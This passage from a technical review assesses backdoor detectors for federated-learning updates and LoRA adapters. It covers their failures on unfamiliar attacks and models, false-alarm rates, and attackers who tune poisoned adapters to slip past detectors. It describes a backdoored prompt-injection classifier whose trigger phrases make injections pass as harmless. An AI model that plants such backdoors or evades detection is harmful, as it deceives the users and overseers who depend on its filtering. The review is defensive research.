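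Newer detectors, which try to identify the malicious clients, were often worse than Krum. The next table covers the fixed patch and includes only rounds that contained an attacker. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates, and Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round. FLAME and DeepSight group similar updates. BackdoorIndicator plants a test task in the global model and checks how the clients' updates affect that task. FLDetector predicts each client's update from that client's history.

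| Detector | CIFAR-10, true positive rate | CIFAR-10, precision | FEMNIST, true positive rate | FEMNIST, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83% | 83% | 26% | 26% |
| FLAME | 12% | 4% | 69% | 14% |
| DeepSight | 10% | 7% | 94% | 58% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 67% | 11% | 43% | 30% |
| FLDetector | 20% | 40% | 21% | 11% |

Flagging clients at random would give a precision of about 15% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on FEMNIST. FLAME and DeepSight had lower precision than this on CIFAR-10, so they were more likely to flag an honest client than a malicious one. Yet DeepSight was the best detector on FEMNIST, where Multi-Krum did poorly despite being given the number of attackers. A server operator could hardly have predicted either result from the other dataset. Poor settings may explain some of the failures, since Dao and colleagues mostly kept the original settings and note that FLAME's grouping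 step is sensitive to them. They also found a bug in the published code for one attack that had seriously weakened that code's version of DeepSight.

Random participation can weaken methods based on history, such as FLDetector. In Dou and colleagues' tests, where every client took part in every round, FLDetector classified 96% to 100% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10 against two of the attacks. In Gabrielli and colleagues' tests, where a different random set of clients turned malicious in each round, it did no better than chance. Neither Dao and colleagues nor Dou and colleagues tested FLANDERS or KeTS, but sampling would hurt FLANDERS, which can forecast a client's model only if the client also took part in the previous round. If each round selects 10 of 100 clients, one selected client in ten will have done so, and if it selects 30 of 3,550, fewer than one in 100 will have. FLANDERS scores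 all the others by their distance from the current global model, and Gabrielli and colleagues accept that in such a setting it becomes a simple rule comparable to Krum.

Detection has a different limit against the two optimised triggers. Multi-Krum caught 82% of the poisoned updates in the IBA attack on CIFAR-10, yet the attack success rate was still 100%. This is partly because these triggers exploit features the model has already learned. Dao and colleagues measured success rates of up to 60% before the attackers had poisoned anything, and inspecting updates cannot prevent that. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum caught only 0.2% of the IBA updates, far below chance, which means that the poisoned updates lay closer to most updates than the honest ones did.

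### When the server sees only the sum

All of these methods require access to each client's update, which secure aggregation is designed to hide from the server. In a common version, every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients' updates are 3 and 5 and their random number is 100, the server receives 103 and −95. Neither number alone reveals a client's update, but they add up to 8, the correct total. With many clients and a separate random number for every weight, the server can recover only the combined update.

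Under secure aggregation, the server can't compute Krum's distances, a forecast error for one client, or the cosine similarity between a client's update and its own. Signature-based detectors such as Quan and colleagues' don't work either, because masked weights are random numbers. Raj P V and colleagues say a server can inspect local updates only without secure aggregation, and Dao and colleagues assume that their server sees every update unencoded.

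Secure aggregation lets a server average local models without seeing them individually. Gabrielli and colleagues assume otherwise when they argue that FLANDERS raises no new privacy problem. They acknowledge that a curious server could use the models to infer things about a client's private data, which is the reason for hiding them. A server that uses secure aggregation can still test the global model before and after a round and undo the round if something looks wrong, but it can't tell which client was responsible.

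## When does a signature-based detector miss an attack?

The near-perfect results of signature-based adapter detectors come from tests where the attack, the base model and the training method had all appeared in the detector's training set, and nobody was trying to evade it. Performance can collapse when any one of these conditions changes. Sometimes a new threshold is enough to fix this, but in other cases the detector's scores no longer help distinguish poisoned adapters from clean ones.

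### An unfamiliar attack

Sun and colleagues trained four versions of PEFTGuard, their classifier of raw adapter weights, each on a different attack against a news-classification model. They then tested every version on all four attacks, which insert a fixed sentence, insert rare words, rewrite the text to fit a grammatical template, or rewrite it in a biblical style. Half of the adapters in every test were clean, so a classifier that flags nothing has an accuracy of 50%. The table gives accuracy, then AUC.

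| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare words | Tested on grammatical template | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% / 0.996 | 54% / 0.851 | 54% / 0.892 | 64% / 0.965 |
| Rare words | 50% / 0.670 | 100% / 1.000 | 50% / 0.722 | 50% / 0.662 |
| Grammatical template | 61% / 0.845 | 57% / 0.828 | 99% / 0.998 | 95% / 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 50% / 0.718 | 50% / 0.795 | 50% / 0.849 | 100% / 1.000 |

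All four attacks share the same clean adapters, and the classifiers trained on rare words and on biblical style made no errors on those adapters in their own tests, so an accuracy of exactly 50% on another attack means that they labeled practically every poisoned adapter as clean. By the same reasoning, the classifier trained on the fixed sentence caught about 9% of the adapters poisoned with rare words and 29% of those poisoned with biblical style.

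The one success, at 95% accuracy, involves two attacks that rewrite the whole text instead of inserting something into it. This similarity may explain the result, although accuracy in the opposite direction was only 50%.

The AUC is often much better than the accuracy because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A detector can miss an attack because poisoned updates don't score higher than clean ones (a ranking failure), or because they do but still fall below the threshold (a threshold failure). In an invented example, a classifier flags scores above 0.5, and adapters poisoned with the familiar attack score about 0.98. Three clean adapters score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and three with an unfamiliar backdoor score 0.03, 0.10 and 0.20. The classifier flags none of the six, so its accuracy is 50%. But its AUC is 0.89, because the poisoned adapter scores higher in eight of the nine clean-poisoned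 pairs. A threshold of 0.05 would have caught two of the three poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

Training a signature-based detector pushes the scores of clean and familiar poisoned adapters towards opposite ends of the scale, with the threshold somewhere in the wide gap between them. An unfamiliar backdoor that shares only part of the signature scores in this gap, on the clean side of the threshold, so the detector misses it.

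A defender could respond by setting the threshold just above the highest clean score, which requires no examples of the new attack. It is hard to tell from the AUC how well this would work. An AUC of 0.85 could mean that 70% of poisoned adapters score above every clean one and the rest are indistinguishable from clean ones. It could also mean that every poisoned adapter scores above 85% of the clean ones but below the other 15%, in which case this threshold would catch nothing.

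Training on several attacks helps a detector recognize unfamiliar ones. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on three attacks, with a loss function that pulls adapters of the same class together, and averaged the weights of three such classifiers. Accuracy on the fourth, unfamiliar attack rose to between 90% and 95%. Accuracy on the familiar attacks fell somewhat, to between 93% and 95% for three of the four combinations of training attacks.

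Most of the gain from averaging seems to come from correcting the threshold. With the grammatical template held out, a single classifier trained on the other three attacks with the new loss function had an accuracy of 68% and an AUC of 0.972. Averaging three classifiers raised accuracy to 91%, but the AUC only to 0.993. The single classifier already ranked the adapters well, and averaging moved more of the poisoned ones past the threshold.

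However, the held-out attacks in this experiment were not very different from the ones used in training. All four poison 5% of the training data for the same task and push the model towards the same label, differing only in the trigger. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested a more varied set of attacks and tasks from the same public collection. Their detector computes 16 statistics, mostly about singular values, for each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) and feeds them to logistic regression. When they trained on three of the four news attacks and held out the other, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99. PEFTGuard, without the averaging and limited to 24 hours of training, scored 0.80 to 0.88.

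On an attack in which a single strange word makes the model produce toxic text, Z-PEFT's AUC was 1.00 when the attack was in the training set and 0.64 when it wasn't, even though the training set in the second case included a related attack triggered by a whole sentence. More variety in training didn't always help. A detector trained only on the biblical style had an AUC of 0.996 on the grammatical-template adapters, but this fell to 0.91 with training on all three other news attacks and to 0.88 with the wider mixture. The study's accuracy figures are little help in judging threshold failure, because Pitzalis and colleagues set each threshold using the true number of poisoned adapters in the test.

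They also tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' detector that uses five numbers per adapter instead of 20. Its average AUC on unfamiliar attacks was 0.48. It did little better on familiar ones, with 0.41 for the grammatical template, 0.45 for rare words and 0.64 for the biblical style, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the poor results. Those five numbers apparently don't capture what poisoning does to these adapters. In principle, anomaly-based detectors don't depend on past attacks, and MIST did well against eight attacks without training on any of them.

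A change in how adapters are trained can reverse a detector's ranking, so that poisoned adapters score as less suspicious than clean ones. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on four LoRA variants. Accuracy was at least 99% on three of them. On AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, accuracy was 50% and the AUC was 0.000.

An AUC of zero means that every clean adapter scored higher than every poisoned one, whereas guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The classifier separated the two groups perfectly but in the wrong order, so reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 1. Accuracy was still 50% because all the scores fell on the same side of the threshold, so every adapter got the same verdict. But a defender would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that the scores should be reversed, and with those it would be simpler to train a new classifier.

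Z-PEFT had the same problem, with an AUC of 0.26 on AdaLoRA when its training set contained only the other methods. Two detectors with very different inputs therefore learned a signal that is reversed in AdaLoRA adapters. The AdaLoRA adapters' low rank of 8 can't explain this alone, because PEFTGuard was 99% accurate on ordinary LoRA adapters of rank 8 after training only on rank 256.

### An unfamiliar base model

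PEFTGuard usually needs a new classifier for each base model because the dimensions differ, so Sun and colleagues tried shrinking adapters from different models to a common size. Detection remained strong, but they left open whether the method would work on a model absent from training. A detector that uses only a model's outputs avoids the dimension mismatch. *ArcGen* (2025) describes one for image classifiers, with an AUC up to 14% higher than MNTD's, an older output-based method. The comparison covered familiar and unfamiliar architectures, and the detector's training images came from classes the tested models had not learned.

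A statistic that a defender can compute for any model may still stop working on a new one. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for Qwen 2.5, a family of language models, to classify prompts as harmless or as injections, meaning text that tries to hijack a language model. The backdoor makes the adapter call any prompt harmless if it starts with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. The main cohort has 34 adapters for the version with 1.5 billion parameters. Four are clean, and the other 30 were trained on 546 clean examples plus 15 to 24 poisoned ones. The average attack success rate rises from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 94% with 24. Some of the backdoors are therefore weak, which makes them a harder and more informative test for a detector.

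The weight-level detector measures how unevenly an adapter changes the model. For each of the 196 weight matrices that the adapter modifies, it computes the size of the update, corrected for the matrix's dimensions:

$$n_j=\frac{\lVert B_jA_j\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_j k_j}},$$

where $d_j$ and $k_j$ are the numbers of rows and columns. The score is the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. Lelle tested 19 such statistics on labelled adapters and this one separated them best, so knowledge of the attack went into the choice. The threshold is the highest clean score.

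The separation was perfect on the small model. Lelle then repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Scores in the table are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean / poisoned adapters | 4 / 30 | 4 / 19 |
| Clean scores | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Poisoned scores | 10.62–11.19 | 5.73–6.42 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 0.46 | 0.053 |
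| Standard deviation of clean scores | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

None of the other statistics did much better on the larger model. The best had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold that flagged none of the clean ones.

The cause is the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. In these experiments it determined the adapter's initial weights, the order of the training data and which examples were poisoned. On the larger model, every adapter trained from one seed scored between 5.73 and 6.00, whether clean or poisoned. Every adapter from another seed scored between 6.23 and 6.42, so even the clean ones outscored every poisoned adapter from the first seed. Poisoning raised scores slightly, but a defender who receives a single adapter can't tell whether a higher score comes from poisoning or from the seed.

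The figures in the table are roughly consistent with this explanation. Poisoning moved the average score by about 4.2 standard deviations on the small model and about 0.25 on the large one. If clean and poisoned scores followed bell curves of equal width, these shifts would produce AUCs of about 0.999 and 0.57, which are close to the measured values given how few adapters there were.

The larger model's cohort includes many adapters with only three to ten poisoned examples, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. But the adapters with 15 poisoned examples had an average attack success rate of 96% and an average score of 6.13, the same average as the clean adapters. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples than the small one and showed less sign of it. Lelle argues that adding more clean adapters wouldn't help, because they could only raise the highest clean score and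 therefore the threshold.

Changing the rank caused a milder failure. Lelle trained three clean and three poisoned adapters for the small model at each of ranks 8 and 32, then applied the threshold of 10.52 from rank 16.

| Rank | Clean scores | Poisoned scores | Flagged at 10.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | none |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | all poisoned, no clean |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | all, including clean |

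Within each rank the AUC was still 1.00, so the failure came only from the threshold. The file that accompanies an adapter normally includes its rank, so a defender can train a few clean adapters at that rank to find the right threshold. No threshold would make the statistic work on the 7-billion-parameter model.

On a third model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but the average size of the updates perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence for using average size instead, because with three adapters on each side, a useless statistic would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and there were many candidate statistics.

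Studies also differ on which properties of an adapter indicate poisoning. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters, the concentration of strength in one direction was among the better signs, while the size of the update was among the worst. In Lelle's small-model cohort, size was an excellent sign, and measures of concentration had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. The studies used different tasks, base models and matrices, so both findings may hold for the adapters they came from. But a defender who applied one study's signature to the other's adapters would have missed most of the attacks.

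### Probing for the trigger

Lelle's other detector runs the adapter instead of reading its weights, and it transferred much better. It places each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the adapter classifies the result as harmless. The phrases include RFC references, citations of other technical standards, claims of authority and strings of rare words. The detector then computes the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. One adapter with 20 poisoned examples had a highest rate of 53% and an average of 9%, a gap of 44 percentage points. The gap for a clean adapter was about 2 percentage points.

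This method is signature-based in the sense that the list describes triggers an attacker might use. It also assumes the defender knows which wrong answer the attacker wants. This is obvious for a security filter, where the attacker wants injections to pass, but would be much less obvious for a general-purpose chatbot.

In the 34-adapter cohort, both statistics perfectly separated clean adapters from poisoned ones, even after Lelle removed the exact trigger from the list, because the backdoor had spread to related phrases. In an adapter with 50 poisoned examples, other RFC references with a section number activated the backdoor 96% of the time, so they also worked as probes. References to other standards with the same structure, such as an ISO number and section, activated it only 17% of the time. The adapter had learned to respond to "RFC" and a number rather than to technical citations in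 general.

The threshold for the gap, 0.025, also worked on the other base models without adjustment. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model it flagged all six poisoned adapters tested, with gaps from 0.38 to 0.85, and on Llama it flagged all three, with gaps of at least 0.17. It also passed the one clean adapter tested on each model, but so few clean adapters provide very little evidence about false alarms. The gap threshold probably transfers better than a threshold on the weight statistic because the gap measures the behaviour itself on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the same thing in every model, while the scale of the weight statistic changes with the model and the rank.

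Detection depends heavily on whether the list contains anything close to the trigger. When Lelle removed all the RFC references, the AUC on the main cohort fell to between 0.91 and 0.93, and the detector caught 25 or 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic. It missed only adapters with fewer than 20 poisoned examples, where the backdoor was unreliable. The stronger backdoors still responded a little to other technical standards, which was enough for the detector to catch them.

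Lelle also trained three adapters on a trigger that left no such trace, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", a longer phrase made mostly of common words. The backdoors worked on 67% to 90% of triggered prompts and responded to close variants of the phrase, but to almost nothing else. With no related phrase on the list, the gaps for the poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the gap for a clean adapter was 0.029. The average rate did slightly better, clearly exceeding its threshold for two of the three poisoned adapters. On the full list, the clean adapter's gap was 0.031, above the 0.025 threshold that had worked for other models, so the detector would have raised a false alarm on the model that supplied the threshold.

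Even a defender who knows the trigger can't always work out which phrases count as related. Given the same poisoned data, the Llama adapters mostly ignored "RFC" and responded to the trigger's opening "per". One of the nonsense phrases on the list, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", also starts with "per", and it activated two of the three backdoors 85% to 90% of the time. Lelle had included that phrase as a control that should do nothing, so the detector succeeded on Llama partly by luck.

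### An attacker who knows the detector

Luck is less likely to help the detector when an attacker has seen the list of phrases and can choose a trigger unlike any of them. Lelle points out this weakness but didn't test such an attacker. Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against one, using poisoned adapters for classifying film reviews. Their attacker knows the detector's public training data and settings and can use them to train a copy. The attacker changes the weights of finished adapters until the copy accepts them, then submits them to the real detector. This attacker has close to complete knowledge of the real detector but doesn't have its fitted weights.

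The table shows the outcomes for random noise and for two related optimisation methods. The attack success rates are averages over the adapters.

| Change to the adapters | Passed as clean | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.9% | 97% |
| Random noise, at its most damaging | 0% | 79% | 65% |
| Optimised, small | 16–21% | 98% | 97% |
| Optimised, medium | 65% | 79% | 97% |
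| Optimised, large | 100% | 41–46% | 83–97% |

Random noise never got a backdoored adapter past PEFTGuard, even when it ruined the model's ordinary performance. Optimised changes got some adapters past, but the more that passed, the weaker the average backdoor became. Sun and colleagues conclude that attackers must sacrifice a lot to evade detection, and they describe PEFTGuard as highly robust.

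The averages support a weaker conclusion than that. In one of the tests where every adapter passed, the average attack success rate was 0.455, with a reported spread of 0.481. If the spread is a standard deviation across adapters, as it seems to be, it is almost as large as it can be. For values between 0 and 1 with this average, the standard deviation can't exceed

$$\sqrt{0.455\times(1-0.455)}\approx 0.498,$$

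and it reaches that limit only if every value is exactly 0 or 1. Most of the adapters must therefore have kept nearly all of the backdoor or almost none of it. An average near 0.46 then suggests that somewhere close to half kept it nearly intact, and all of those got past the detector with their ordinary accuracy unharmed.

An attacker needs only one adapter that passes the detector and keeps a strong backdoor, and they can measure each candidate's attack success rate before choosing which to publish. The relevant figure would be the share of adapters that meet both conditions, which Sun and colleagues don't report. A weakened backdoor may also still be harmful. Sun and colleagues designed PEFTGuard to catch even backdoors that seldom work, so it is a little odd to count a 41% success rate as a failed attack.

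The attacker's copy of the detector had the same training data and settings as the original. A hub that kept its training adapters private would make its detector harder to copy. A defender could also add evasive adapters to the training set, though the tests don't show how much this would help.

The trade-off holds only for attackers who modify an adapter after training. Someone who publishes an adapter usually controls its training and could try to train it to evade the detector from the start. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that this would also weaken the backdoor, but they call the question open.

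## How often are clean updates flagged?

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but when attacks are rare it can mean that most alarms are false. Suppose a hub checks 10,000 adapters, 10 of them poisoned, with a detector that has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 9 or 10 of the poisoned adapters and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones. That makes about 109 alarms, of which only 9% are right. In general, if a share $p$ of all updates is poisoned, the share of alarms that are right is

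$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the hub gets about 10 false alarms and about half of all its alarms are right. At 0.01%, the share is 90%. Catching more attacks barely helps. A detector that caught all 10 poisoned adapters but still flagged 1% of the clean ones would be right 9.1% of the time instead of 8.7%.

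The argument comes from intrusion detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Suppose a detector flags all 20 of those records. If it also flags one in 100,000 harmless records, only two-thirds of its alarms are right. If it flags one in 1,000, about 2% are right. Axelsson also concluded, from research on people who run power stations and paper mills, that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false.

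Nobody knows what share of the adapters on a public hub is poisoned, but experiments use shares far higher than one in 1,000. Half of the adapters in PEFTGuard's tests were poisoned, and Dou and colleagues made 30% of clients malicious by default. If half the adapters in a test were poisoned, 99% of the hub detector's alarms would be correct, and if 30% were poisoned, 98% would be. Precision measured in such a test is therefore a poor estimate of precision in use.

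A detector whose flags are usually wrong can still save work, because reviewers check 109 adapters instead of 10,000. But if the hub automatically rejects every flagged adapter, it turns away about 100 honest uploaders to stop 9 or 10 attackers.

### What a perfect score on 50 clean updates establishes

Many detectors have raised no false alarms in tests, but the tests were small. If the true false positive rate is $q$, the chance of no false alarms among $n$ clean updates is $(1-q)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

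$$q = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Test without false alarms | Clean updates | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner for language models | 13 | 20.6% |
| MIST, after a single update | 40 | 7.2% |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, one model family | 50 | 5.8% |
| The same, three families together | 150 | 2.0% |

The 2.0% false-alarm rate applies to the method for building detectors rather than to any one detector, because each model family has its own detector. If the true rate were 5.8%, the hub would get about 580 false alarms, and fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. To establish a rate below 0.1%, a defender would need 2,995 clean updates with no false alarms, and would have to train most of them for the purpose.

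The formula also assumes that the tested updates are a random sample of those the detector will check later. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues made their clean test adapters much as they made the calibration ones. Adapters that strangers upload to a hub vary more, so the true false-positive rate there could be above the limit in the table.

### Drift after repeated clean updates

An anomaly-based detector can also become less accurate when its clean reference is out of date, even without an attack. Pasini and colleagues tested this with MIST, which compares an update with practice updates made from clean data. When they put the model through one extra round of clean fine-tuning before making the test updates, but kept the old clean reference, average accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.89.

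The column labels in Pasini and colleagues' table of results appear to be out of order. For the BadNet attack on CIFAR-10, the table lists 10 true positives, 9 false positives, 1 false negative and 0 true negatives. That would make only 10 of the 20 verdicts right, but the table gives an accuracy of 95%. If the order is instead true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, 19 verdicts are right, which is 95%. This order also gives ten poisoned and ten clean models in every row and reproduces 30 of the 32 accuracies. The two exceptions look like misprints. For one of them, on CelebA, the reported average accuracy for the dataset matches the counts, not the printed figure.

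| Dataset | Clean models flagged, before | Clean models flagged, after | Poisoned models flagged, before | Poisoned models flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| SVHN | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 72 of 80 | 77 of 80 |
| GTSRB | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| CelebA | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 57 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Total | 0 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 286 of 320 | 297 of 320 |

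Flagging six of 40 clean models is a false positive rate of 15%, against a nominal 0.1%. With so few models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%. The drop in accuracy understates the problem, because half of the verdicts were on poisoned models, where MIST did slightly better than before. Someone whose updates are nearly all clean would see an accuracy close to 85%. If they updated the model every month and the rate stayed at 15%, they could expect nearly two false alarms a year, compared with about one every 80 years at the nominal rate.

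The cause is drift. MIST's practice updates come from fine-tuning a freshly trained model for the first time, while the update under test is a second fine-tune. Even a modest difference between the two can greatly raise the false positive rate. In the earlier two-class example of MIST's score, clean updates have a standard deviation of 0.02 in each class, and the threshold gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. If later clean updates change both classes by 0.02 more on average, the rate rises to about 2%, and if they change both by 0.04 more, it rises to 23%.

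Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the clean reference when new clean data becomes available. With their settings, that means another 15 training runs from scratch and 15 fine-tunes. It also requires data the owner trusts, but the owner is using a detector because nobody has fully inspected the new data. Pasini and colleagues tested only one extra round, so it is unclear how quickly the false positive rate would rise over a long series of updates, or how often the owner would need a new reference.

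### Honest clients with unusual data

In federated learning, clean updates differ because clients hold different data. A client's update is roughly an average of the updates that each class of examples would produce, weighted by each class's share of the client's data. Suppose hospitals are training a model with two weights to recognise a common disease and a rare one. Examples of the common disease push the weights by (5, 1), and examples of the rare disease push them by (0, 6). A hospital with 20% rare cases then sends 0.8 × (5, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 6) = (4, 2). The server takes the median change to each weight across all the hospitals, here (4, 1.75), and measures each update's distance from that point.

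| Client | Rare cases | Update | Distance from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0% | (5, 1) | 1.25 |
| Hospital B | 10% | (4.5, 1.5) | 0.56 |
| Hospital C | 20% | (4, 2) | 0.25 |
| Hospital D | 30% | (3.5, 2.5) | 0.90 |
| Hospital E, a specialist clinic | 80% | (1, 5) | 4.42 |
| Attacker | – | (4, 0) | 1.75 |

The honest clinic is much further out than the attacker, so no cut-off can catch the attacker without also flagging the clinic. If the server drops the clinic and keeps the attacker, the average update is (4.2, 1.4) instead of the honest hospitals' average of (3.6, 2.4), and the model learns less about the rare disease.

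The clinic's update is a genuine mixture of the two diseases, whereas the attacker's would require a negative share of rare cases. Distance doesn't capture this difference, but *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a kind of federated learning that gives more weight to clients for whom the model works badly. Each client multiplies its update by a power of its own loss, so an honest update may be large, and size alone can't distinguish it from one an attacker has enlarged. The server uses 20 trusted examples per class to estimate the update each class would produce. It first rejects updates that are implausibly large, then those that a mixture of these class updates fits worst.

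Across four datasets, FUSE rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the honest updates from high-loss clients. Its theory covers only clients that differ in their mix of classes, so FUSE might still mistake a hospital with an unusual scanner for an attacker. As written, the algorithm also rejects a fixed number of updates every round. If it is set for four attackers and there are none, it rejects four honest updates.

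*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested rules for combining updates, such as the median, on real medical data split by the institution or region it came from. These rules reduce the influence of outliers without flagging anyone. When they ignored the size of each hospital's dataset, they consistently gave less influence to whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. For heart disease, this was the smallest of four, a Swiss hospital with 30 training patients. For breast cancer and skin lesions, the larger institutions tended to lose influence, so having plenty of data does not prevent an institution's updates from looking unusual.

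Measured false positive rates for federated detectors vary widely. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), which groups clients by errors computed from their models' activation maps, reports near-zero false positives with uneven client data. Dao and colleagues tested detectors mostly with their original settings. The true positive rates and precision they measured imply that FLAME flagged roughly half of the honest updates on CIFAR-10, and that DeepSight flagged roughly a quarter on CIFAR-10 and 8% on FEMNIST.

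One response is to adjust the detector in every round. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that raises each entry of a normalised update to a fixed power, which exaggerates the differences between clients. A high power can make honest clients with unusual data look malicious, while a low power can cause the detector to miss a subtle backdoor. FAROS therefore lowers the power when clients' updates are widely spread and raises it when they are close together. Lowering the power protects unusual honest clients, but it also makes the detector less sensitive to attackers in that round.

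### Who pays for a false alarm

According to *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), wrongly flagged clients may suffer unfair damage to their reputation, be excluded from later tasks and lose payments for taking part, and they may stop participating. Wrongly flagging an update also harms the people whose data made it unusual, such as the patients with the rare disease in the invented example, because the global model learns less from cases like theirs.

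False alarms do more harm over repeated rounds if the server permanently removes any client it flags. If each honest client has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm in each round, 95% of honest clients will be gone after 300 rounds. Dou and colleagues judge every client afresh in each round because permanent removal could exclude honest ones. But false alarms caused by unusual data are not independent, so a low average false positive rate can hide the repeated rejection of one client. With 100 honest clients, a rate of 1% could mean that the server rejects the same clinic in every round and never rejects anyone else.

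Malkani's experiments also indicate how much the other participants lose when an honest one is excluded. He compared training runs with and without the largest hospital, using robust rules that don't weight hospitals by size. Leaving out its honest data lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points for heart disease and 7.5 to 10.4 points for skin lesions. When the same hospital was malicious, its attack lowered accuracy by only a further 2.3 to 3.8 points for skin lesions and at most 2.6 for heart disease. Under these rules, wrongly excluding a large hospital could therefore do more harm than missing an attack by it. This comparison covers attacks that lower accuracy. The harm from a backdoor would have to be weighed differently, because it might not lower accuracy at all.

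A server can limit the harm from false alarms by reducing a flagged client's influence instead of removing the client. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) scales down flagged clients' updates but still includes them in the average. This also leaves correctly flagged attackers with some influence.

### Unusual or malicious?

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made a more general objection to anomaly detection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on network intrusions. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful outliers. An anomaly detector can identify unusual activity, but the operator wants to know whether it is an attack. They called this the semantic gap. Network traffic varies so widely, even without attacks, that much unusual activity is harmless.

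The objection applies well to federated learning, where the detector correctly identifies the specialist clinic as unusual. It also applies to a hub that receives adapters from thousands of strangers. It seems weaker for the owner of a maintained model, who decides how to train it and can make practice updates in the same way. A network operator has no such control over normal traffic. Even so, one extra round of clean fine-tuning was enough to give MIST a false positive rate of about 15%, and its score doesn't show what is wrong with a flagged update. An owner may still want to know about unusual updates, for example to catch a training run that has gone wrong, but that is a different use from detecting attacks.

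Signature-based detectors may raise fewer false alarms, since they look for traits of attacks. The intrusion detection results that Axelsson reviewed seem to support this, though they included only one study of anomaly-based detectors. The detectors in that study had false alarm rates at least ten times higher than his target, while the best signature-based detector came close to it. He also noticed that when testers introduced new attacks, the signature-based detectors caught far fewer of them but raised no more false alarms. He suspected that false alarms didn't increase because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless background traffic.

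Tests of adapter detectors have the same weakness. In PEFTGuard's tests on unfamiliar attacks, only the poisoned adapters changed, so the tests didn't measure how often it would flag clean adapters if honest uploaders started training differently.

False alarms appeared when researchers changed the clean adapters. For instance, the threshold Lelle set on rank-16 adapters flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32. Three adapters is a very small sample, but the result still implies a false positive rate of at least 37% at 95% confidence. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues train a separate detector for each model family and don't report how many clean adapters a detector would flag in a family it wasn't trained on.

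It is therefore doubtful that signature-based detectors raise fewer false alarms once models or training methods change. Settling this would require running both kinds of detector on the same clean updates made after such a change, which neither Lelle nor Pasini and colleagues did. In practice, the false alarm rate depends largely on whether the defender can see the change. A defender can normally read an adapter's rank from its configuration file and reset the threshold, but the file doesn't normally give the learning rate, which caused the false alarms in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*.

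## When does an anomaly-based detector miss an attack?

An anomaly-based detector accepts any update close enough to its clean reference. An attacker who knows the detector therefore needs only one harmful update inside the accepted region.

A detector can accept a larger deviation in one class than one might expect from its threshold. MIST gives an update a single score for all its classes together. With two classes that vary independently, the cut-off is 13.82, so an update that is average in one class can be 3.7 standard deviations off in the other. With 43 such classes, the cut-off is about 77.5, and an update that is average in the other 42 can be 8.8 standard deviations off in one. A clean update scores 43 on average because it deviates a little in every class, but an attacker could concentrate all the allowed deviation in one class.

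Distances between weights have the same weakness, which FLTracer tries to reduce by scoring parts of an update separately.

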